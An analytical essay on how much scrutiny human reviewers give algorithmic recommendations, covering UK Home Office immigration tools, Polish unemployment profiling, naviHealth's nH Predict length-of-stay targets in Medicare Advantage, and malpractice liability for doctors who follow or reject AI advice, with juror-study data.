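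IPIC's recommendations are used in decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments. Training materials also mention the conditions of immigration bail and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit can keep their right to stay. The department has refused to give a full list of the actions IPIC can recommend, saying that migrants would submit false information to get favorable results. Privacy International replies that people can't learn how to fool a tool just from knowing what it recommends. That seems right for a list of actions, but less so for the conditions in each rule.

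### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation

Privacy International obtained documents showing how officials use IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. IPIC identifies a person's record and presents a recommended action, which the official can accept or reject. She must provide an explanation if she rejects it, but need not write anything if she accepts it. She can later change either choice, but has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

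Having to explain a rejection raises the official's threshold for departing from the tool's recommendation, as it did on the housing form. The effect of the time limits is harder to predict. Privacy International counts them among the "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny, but an unsure official might reject because the longer limit gives her more time to correct a mistake. The limits probably matter more after the initial decision. A manager who dislikes a rejection has longer to ask for a change than a lawyer has to get an acceptance withdrawn, so over time more rejections could become acceptances than the reverse.

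An acceptance may set other work in motion, such as letters or travel bookings, that staff cannot easily undo, whereas a rejection leaves things as they were. This may be an innocent reason why the form requires less of officials when they accept. But if acceptances are harder to undo, officials should have to think more carefully before making them.

A better defence of the form is that the Home Office can learn from the reasons for rejections where its rules are failing. If fifty officials reject the same recommendation because the passport on file has expired, someone can add a condition to the rule. Asking for an explanation every time an official agrees would mostly produce the sentence "the conditions are met", and would use up the time that IPIC is supposed to save. But the explanations cover only the errors that officials catch. A rule that produces many bad recommendations will look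 accurate if officials accept them all.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 also required reasons only for departures, but the recommendation there was lenient, so the rule favored defendants. When IPIC recommends enforcement, the same rule works against the migrant, because the official has to write a reason for not taking action. English courts place the burden on the government in detention cases. A detained migrant who sues for false imprisonment has to prove only that the Home Office detained him, and the department must then prove that it had lawful authority, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lumba* in 2011.

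That contrast needs some qualification, because IPIC recommends only that officials consider an action, and they must give detainees written reasons for detention whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation. A careless acceptance does little harm beyond wasting time if a second official reviews the whole file afresh before anyone is detained, but the recommendation goes unchecked if the second official assumes that the first one checked it. The documents that Privacy International has described do not show which is more common. The group suspects that backlogs and targets lead staff to rubber-stamp recommendations, but it infers this from the design of the form.

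### The tool for ankle tags

The Home Office can require people on immigration bail to wear a GPS ankle tag, and it reviews each case every three months to decide whether tracking is still appropriate. Officials can use the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) for these reviews. Privacy International says the tool can calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before a person may swap the ankle tag for a device not attached to the body, and can recommend at each review whether to keep the tag or make the swap.

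The reviewer can accept or reject the recommendation. Typically the choice is between continuing with the tag and moving the person to the other device, which also tracks its holder by GPS. Neither option prompts the reviewer to ask whether the Home Office should be tracking the person at all. Officials might stop the monitoring by some other route, but they would have to think of it themselves, and a count of rejected recommendations would not show whether they ever did.

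The harm score limits reviewers even more because it fixes a minimum period in advance. A reviewer who would have removed the tag after three months may have to wait for that period to end. Privacy International argues that the score is a decision made solely by automated processing. This argument is stronger than the one about accepting and rejecting, provided no official approves the score before it takes effect.

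Part of the burden also falls on the person wearing the tag. Privacy International found signs of an unpublished policy under which the tool automatically treats any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. A tag can lose contact because its wearer cut it off or because its battery ran down. A wearer who does not know that the tool has recorded the gap as a breach has no reason to explain it.

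### Privacy International's complaint

On August 18, 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. Much of the complaint concerns matters other than human review. The group argues that the Home Office gave people no information about IPIC and only patchy information about the EMRT, reused data collected for other purposes, and never carried out a separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT. The department had relied on its assessment of IPIC, saying the two tools worked similarly.

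The group argues that officials accept recommendations with little scrutiny and that the tools' design encourages this. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make the processing lawful. Computer Weekly reported that the department could be banned from unlawfully using the algorithms to recommend deportations.

The Home Office's answer, given to the Guardian in 2024, is that a human remains responsible for each decision. This is true in that somebody always clicks and officials have the authority to reject the tool's recommendation, but an official can be responsible for a decision while reviewing it very little.

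The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint. Its November 2024 decision about IPIC, on a freedom of information request, concerned what the Home Office had to disclose, not whether the tool was lawful. The ICO did act against the department on a related matter in March 2024, when it issued an enforcement notice over a pilot that had put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants. It found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive the tracking was.

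### The test of meaningful human involvement

UK data protection law places special conditions on significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. For years the law did not specify how much a human had to do before a decision stopped being solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law two months before the complaint, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

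The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A minister can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore, with Parliament's approval, specify that clicking "accept" counts.

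The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, is more concrete. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it, consider all the available input data and other factors, and not apply recommendations routinely. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

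IPIC meets this test's authority requirement because officials can reject any recommendation. Competence is harder to judge. An official needs to know which conditions triggered the recommendation, and she needs time and access to records that might contradict it. Disagreeing takes her longer because the tool asks for reasons only when she rejects a recommendation.

The form mainly harms the Home Office's ability to show that officials review the outputs they accept. An official who reads the whole file before accepting has been meaningfully involved, and one who accepts without reading has not, but neither has to give an explanation. Data protection law makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies, so the Home Office would need other evidence about its acceptances, such as case notes, the time officials spend on each file, or an audit with deliberately planted errors.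 The form does not in itself make a decision solely automated, but it collects reasons only for rejections, where the department least needs evidence of review.

The explanations for rejections would not make up for this. The ICO's hiring manager example implies that an organisation must look at each group of decisions separately. An office could keep excellent records of why it rejected 5% of recommendations for removal and still accept the other 95% automatically.

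A court reviewing the legality of a decision would face the same gap. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, writes that English law forbids officials to delegate their discretion or to "fetter" it by binding themselves to a fixed rule. Sales adds that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or the requirements of fairness may impose one, and that courts are reluctant to accept reasons constructed after the event. A migrant whom an official decided to leave alone has no cause to sue. Most who sue will be people against whom an official accepted a recommendation, and IPIC contains no explanation recorded when those decisions were made. Sales counts a good audit trail among the advantages of automation, but a trail that explains only rejections would be of little use in these cases.

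The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The older law prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. The 2025 Act generally allows them, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which IPIC processes. There is an exception to those limits where the law authorises the decision and it serves a substantial public interest. The Home Office already relies on "substantial public interest" to justify its use of such data. The department might therefore keep the tool even if it lost the argument about human involvement, but it would have to tell people about the automated decision. Privacy International says it has not been doing so.

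It is also hard to say which decision the test applies to. The Home Office can argue that selecting a case for consideration has no legal effect on anyone, and that the significant decision comes later, when an official decides to detain or remove the person. This argument becomes weaker the more that official relies on the selection. It is weakest for the harm score, which seems to determine directly how long someone must wear a tag.

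The government has set itself a similar standard outside data protection law. Its AI Playbook, first published in February 2025, tells departments to keep "meaningful human control at the right stage". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, applies the Playbook to two asylum tools. One summarises the applicant's interview and the other searches for information about the applicant's country. Neither recommends a decision, so the official has nothing to accept or reject. But in a pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, and the opinion criticises the lack of any way to cross-reference them. Requiring reasons for deference would not help an official who reads a summary that omits an account of torture, because she would not know that she was deferring. She could give full written reasons for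 refusing asylum without knowing that anything was missing.

### Unemployment profiling in Poland

No departure rate for IPIC appears to be public. The Home Office could presumably calculate one, since officials record whether they accept or reject each recommendation. A single rate could hide a split like the one at ICE, so separate rates for removal, bail conditions and the other actions would be more useful.

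Poland used a system with a similar structure and did release a rate. From 2014, its job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated the profile from those answers and registration data such as age, education and time out of work. People in the first profile were supposedly close to finding work and got little beyond job listings and advice. The second profile gave access to most forms of help, including training. The third shut out those the system rated furthest from employment from most programs.

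*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, reported that about 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could change the computer's choice but had to justify it when they did. They changed about six in every thousand profiles (0.58%). If the computer had put just 5% of people in the wrong profile, or fifty per thousand, the clerks could have corrected at most six of those mistakes.

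There is no comparison group of clerks who could change profiles without giving a justification, so the effect of that duty cannot be isolated. Niklas, in a 2019 article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, mentioned other causes, including lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. It is also unclear how many profiles were wrong. The third profile was partly a way of rationing help, and no later event could prove that a person did not belong in it, in the way that a missed court date can prove a prediction wrong.

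The rate also leaves out departures that clerks made before the computer produced a profile. Researchers who interviewed job centre staff found that some adjusted how they asked the questions or recorded the answers to get the result they thought suitable. A clerk who wanted a man to qualify for training could record him as more willing to travel for work, and the computer would then put him in the second profile, leaving no override to justify. If this was common, the 0.58% rate understates how much judgment clerks used, but they used it by falsifying the record. A one-sided burden makes honest departures harder and so gives people a reason to look for dishonest ones, an effect that the simple model of the reviewer's choice leaves out.

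Unemployed people had no formal right to appeal against their profile, so a mistake the clerk did not correct was likely to stand. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down part of it because a ministerial regulation, instead of a statute, determined which personal data the job centres collected. This objection did not depend on how often clerks changed the profiles. The government could have kept profiling by putting the list of data into a statute, but by then the state audit office had criticised profiling as ineffective and many job centres wanted to end it. Poland abolished it in 2019.

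## Medicare Advantage: managers who penalise departures from a predicted length of stay

An official rule required Polish job centre clerks to justify changing a profile. Managers at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing home stays for American health insurers, created a similar burden though no law required it. They measured staff against a computer's prediction of how long patients would stay and questioned those who missed it.

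### Paying for care after a hospital stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing homes for the care they provide. In Medicare Advantage, which covered more than half of eligible people by 2023, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member. The insurer must cover nearly everything traditional Medicare covers, but it makes more money when members use less care.

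Insurers can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides rehabilitation, cost about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,900. An insurer can reject the request for admission, in a check called prior authorization, or approve it and later stop paying. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days. Ending a stay sooner can be right, since nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary and most people would rather be at home.

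NaviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate when a patient will be ready for discharge. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the program for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's medical problems and answers questions from menus, such as whether the patient can read a newspaper and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The program compares him with similar patients in a database of six million and predicts his length of stay and discharge date. For one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

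That figure is a prediction, and stopping payment on day 17 is a separate decision. The prediction reflects how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't afford to remain, and the program learns from their stays too. Even if the prediction were a perfect average, many patients would need to stay longer.

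In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of treatment. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

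### Targets of 3% and 1%

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay 101.

Pooling patients gives the target some flexibility, because a short stay can offset a long one, but a 1% margin leaves very little room for chance. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, and the predictions are right on average. Suppose also that individual stays have a standard deviation of 8 days, a made-up figure. The expected total is 459 days, and the target allows about 4.6 more. The total has a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27), so a case manager with no influence over anyone's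 stay would miss the target about 46% of the time. She can improve her odds by recommending that the longest stays end.

Former employees said they risked discipline, including dismissal, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Managers asked whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. NaviHealth fired one case manager, Amber Lynch, in spring 2023 after placing her on a performance plan. She said her failures included missing both the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines.

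A Home Office official can reject an IPIC recommendation by writing an explanation. According to the former employees, a naviHealth case manager could not excuse a missed target this way, because the target was based only on days, regardless of the reason for missing it. A company spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors would look into why someone had missed it, and that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care. The two accounts differ on whether a good explanation was enough to excuse a missed target. The documents establish that the targets existed, but the evidence of how managers enforced them comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

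NaviHealth also expected nursing homes to justify longer stays. If a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, a training document told case managers to reply that the prediction already accounted for severity, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Either way, the default was discharge on the predicted day.

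UnitedHealth's general reply is that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage. It says medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. Case managers assembled the records, ran the program and either pressed for more days or recommended a denial, which a physician had to approve. But the prediction could still influence the physician indirectly, through a case manager whose performance was judged against it. In 2021, when staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer stays, a supervisor told them that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they sent.

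### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers on how often they denied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
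| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for it. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the rise, but the evidence that nH Predict did is weaker. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017 without a similar rise, and CVS denied a larger share than UnitedHealthcare in every year. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate also rose from 44% to 71% at inpatient rehabilitation facilities and from 54% to 84% at long-term acute care hospitals. NaviHealth does not use nH Predict at either kind of facility, according to a company declaration in the lawsuit described below.

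The table also covers admissions, but the targets applied to the length of stays already under way. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, although one current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used it to screen admission requests until summer 2023. A better test would compare the share of stays that ended on or near the predicted day before and after managers tightened the targets.

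### Reversals on appeal

Insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

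The 95% covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all denials. Of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If the other 820 were all correct, about 17% of denials were wrong, and if none were, about 99% were wrong. Patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, or they may have relatives who are more persistent. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal supplied records that were missing from the original request.

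The same problem affects the "90% error rate" often quoted from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that they say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, out of 10,000 patients with denials, 20 appealed and 18 won. Those 20 appeals provide almost no information about the other 9,980 denials, or about how many days nH Predict's estimates were off.

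A random sample of denials avoids this problem. In a 2022 audit that the Senate subcommittee cites, the inspector general sampled requests that insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% should have been approved. The audit does not measure nH Predict's errors either, because it covered many kinds of care and came before the targets, but the same method could be used to measure them.

The reversal rate does provide some evidence about insurers' incentives. An insurer that loses an appeal over admission pays for care it should have covered anyway, and it keeps the money if nobody appeals a wrongful denial.

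Appeals against the end of a stay work differently because an outside contractor hears them. A patient who wins may gain only a few days. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could begin another review. NaviHealth said a repeat denial can be justified when an obstacle to going home disappears, such as when someone installs a ramp, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a woman who lost two appeals and then a hearing before a judge, even though UnitedHealthcare sent nobody.

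### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his family's lawyers say he stayed in the facility until his death a year later, at a cost of about $150,000. His estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, seeking to represent other members as a class. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), they allege that UnitedHealth used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion and dismissed those who deviated from the predictions.

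In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealthcare stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that an algorithm made them instead. The case may depend on whether a physician who signs a denial has made the decision, even if the prediction largely determined what the physician saw.

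In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the program's source code or underlying data. The court refused to let UnitedHealth begin with the narrower question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The order does not settle whether the program in fact decided coverage.

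The families had until September 14, 2026 to submit expert evidence supporting class certification. Their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes a new defense that UnitedHealth wants to raise against the claim that members overpaid for insurance. By autumn the court had not certified a class, and no court has ruled on whether the targets led to wrongful denials.

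### Rules that apply only to denials

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances, not from an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first.

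Two states have similar laws for the insurers they regulate. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also bars insurers from using a tool that relies solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent medical judgment. Neither law would have governed most of naviHealth's work, because federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

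These laws let a computer approve care without review, but require a clinician for a denial. The burden depends on the outcome, whatever the system recommended. If a program proposes ending a stay, a clinician has to examine the case before agreeing, and if it proposes more care, an insurer that disagrees needs a clinician to make the denial. The reasoning is that a mistaken denial can leave a sick person without care, while a mistaken approval mostly costs money. Automatic approvals also save time, but insurers may not want many of them. CVS tested a model designed to maximize approvals and found that it approved too many requests the company thought should be denied.

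The disputed denials occurred even though Medicare already required a physician to review a case before it was denied. The three insurers told the Senate that their automated tools could only approve requests, yet UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose. Sending a case to a physician can even hurt the patient's chances of approval. Until November 2023, naviHealth required frontline staff to refer most requests from permanent nursing home residents to its physicians, who almost always denied them, according to employees. The company disputed this and said the cases were complex.

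A clinician's duty to review denials also does not cancel the pressure of a performance target. Suppose a case manager faces a penalty of 5 units when she recommends a longer stay, and a new law adds 2 units of work to each denial. Even if one person bore both burdens, denial would still be easier by 3 units. At naviHealth, the physician would do the extra work while the case manager still faced the full penalty, so her incentive would not change.

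The requirement to consider individual circumstances could have more effect if auditors compare the stated reasons with the medical records. Federal audits under the new rules began in January 2024. Two months earlier, naviHealth had lifted its restrictions on frontline staff and given them more discretion, which it attributed to an internal review. But HHS OIG found that in June 2024 insurers and their contractors were still denying 40% of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of those from everyone else.

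A rule could forbid insurers from rating staff by how closely patients' stays match a prediction. Another option is to use random audits to find wrongful denials and count these against the staff responsible. Counting appeals would be riskier, because a case manager can lower the number by talking patients out of appealing. NaviHealth already tracked appeals for each case manager, and Lynch said her supervisor treated a high number as a sign that she had not explained enough to her patients.

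## Malpractice law: who is blamed when a doctor departs from an AI's advice

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice usually has to defend that choice in court only if the treatment goes badly and the patient sues. In the United States, jurors with no medical training often judge the choice. By contrast, a case manager at naviHealth could get into trouble for missing a target even if no patient came to harm.

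A patient who sues for malpractice must prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law expects of doctors. A wrong decision is not enough to prove a breach, because a competent doctor can choose sensibly and still get a bad result.

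American courts long measured the standard of care by custom, so a doctor who did what average competent colleagues would have done was fairly safe from liability. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes a steady move away from custom. By 2009 almost half of the states asked what a reasonable physician would have done, and a court applying that test can find a whole profession careless. Washington's Supreme Court had already done so in 1974. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the court held that they should have, because the test was cheap and the disease does serious damage.

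English law has a similar safeguard for doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as the practice has a logical basis (Berz 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In both countries the patient carries the burden of proof, whatever a computer recommended. But the recommendation can be evidence, and jurors who learn that it was right may expect a better explanation from the doctor who rejected it.

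### Which mistakes lead to court

A doctor can follow or reject an AI's advice, and the advice can be correct or wrong. Patients do well when the doctor follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice, so they have reason to sue only when the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, also considered whether the AI had recommended standard care. They expected courts to hold doctors liable for rejecting a correct recommendation of standard care or following an incorrect recommendation of unusual care. Doctors would not be liable for following an incorrect recommendation of standard care or rejecting a correct recommendation of unusual care. On this view, liability depends only on whether the patient got standard care, whatever the AI advised. Malpractice law compares a doctor's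 care with what other doctors do, and few others will be giving an unusual dose when an AI first recommends it.

The safest way for a doctor to use an AI is then as a "confirmatory tool", a phrase quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. This wastes much of the AI's value, because an AI can improve on standard care only when it recommends something different.

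Price and colleagues did not expect this to last. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that courts would accept reliance on an AI as a defense for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested these predictions on American adults in March 2020, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to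 7 where higher ratings mean less risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 American adults in 2023 and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent.

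| What the doctor did | Liability expected in 2019 | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice to give the standard dose | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected right advice to give the standard dose | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed wrong advice to give a nonstandard dose | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
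| Rejected right advice to give a nonstandard dose | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

If jurors cared only about standard care, a doctor who refused to give 4,500 mg should have scored much better than one who agreed. In 2020 the doctor who refused scored slightly worse, and in 2023 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

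In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points higher when they gave the dose the AI had recommended, whichever dose that was. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68, whatever the AI had recommended, so these participants cared more about agreement with the AI than about custom, though they cared about both.

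Among Americans surveyed in 2023, the AI's support had an effect of 0.42 and the standard dose had an effect of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication. The pattern did recur, but the AI's effect was about two thirds smaller than in the earlier survey. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the drop does not necessarily mean that people had become less impressed by AI.

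The German physicians rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice as highly as one who gave the standard dose on its advice. The German public put more weight on standard care. If the physicians are typical of court experts, an AI's recommendation could protect a doctor more in Germany than Price and colleagues expected it to in America. But the physician sample was small and came from four academic hospitals, where doctors may be unusually comfortable with such tools.

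The studies greatly simplify a trial. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. In the 2020 study, Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 401 people in one group and 284 in another. The results held when they included everyone who finished. Most ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so a lower rating does not necessarily mean that a juror would have found against the doctor.

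Every participant read about a doctor who had received AI advice. The studies therefore cannot show whether following the advice reduces a doctor's blame or rejecting it increases it, since either would produce the same gap between the two doctors. Researchers would need to compare both with a doctor who used no AI.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues made this comparison in a 2025 study. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

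Some participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality while working without AI. Others read that an AI had also missed it, or that an AI had flagged it. Two more groups read one of these AI versions and also learned the AI's error rate. The group whose AI missed the abnormality read that 1% of the scans it marks as clear contain one, and the group whose AI flagged it read that half of the AI's flags are false alarms. The table gives the percentage of each group that sided with the patient.

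| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When jurors were not told the AI's error rates, the share siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher if the doctor missed a bleed that the AI had flagged than if there was no AI. If the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 6.3 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance, so agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the doctor little protection.

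The error rates made a large difference in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people tend to think AI is magic, and are kinder to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% rate of false alarms better than the 1% figure, because an AI that is right about 99 out of 100 clear scans sounds excellent. Jurors may have reasoned instead that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see. If so, better AI would do more to protect doctors who agree with it. In the cancer case, the error rates changed verdicts by only 6 or 7 points, which may be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 140 people.

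A later experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the same brain-bleed case to test whether blame depends on how the radiologist uses the AI. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose bleed the AI correctly flagged but the radiologist missed. The patient received a blood thinner and then suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, without the AI.

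The lower figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, so forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may remove most of the penalty. This is somewhat strange, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice. Jurors may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the radiologist had a view to compare with the AI's. Hospitals would have to pay for the extra reading time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

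Researchers rely on invented cases partly because real ones are scarce. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice disputes also settle privately.

### When AI advice becomes the standard of care

Froomkin and colleagues start from malpractice law's tendency to require better technology as it becomes available, rather than from its preference for custom, as Price and colleagues did. Courts began to require X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the machines appeared, and before long failing to take one was obvious negligence. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Diagnostic software could spread even faster, because a clinic only has to send its data to a computer elsewhere.

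They argue that once an AI diagnoses a disease demonstrably better than doctors do, a reasonable doctor will use it, and a hospital that doesn't will be negligent. Doctors who rely on it will meet the professional standard, while those who prefer their own judgment will choose the option with more errors. Doctors will therefore follow the AI unless they can give good reasons not to. A doctor who overrides it will take a "terrible malpractice risk", because a patient who is harmed can point out that the AI had the better record.

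Froomkin and colleagues predict this result but fear that doctors would stop overriding the AI, so that medical databases would fill up with the results of its own decisions. If it consistently misread some set of symptoms, no doctor would try anything else, and nobody would find out that another treatment worked better. They also warn that courts can adopt a technology too early. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labor would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined this finding, but patients went on winning malpractice cases.

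There is already some evidence that AI can do better than doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 92% on its own. Doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Doctors with access evidently made poor use of it. Requiring them to explain their disagreements with it might have helped, though the trial did not test such a rule.

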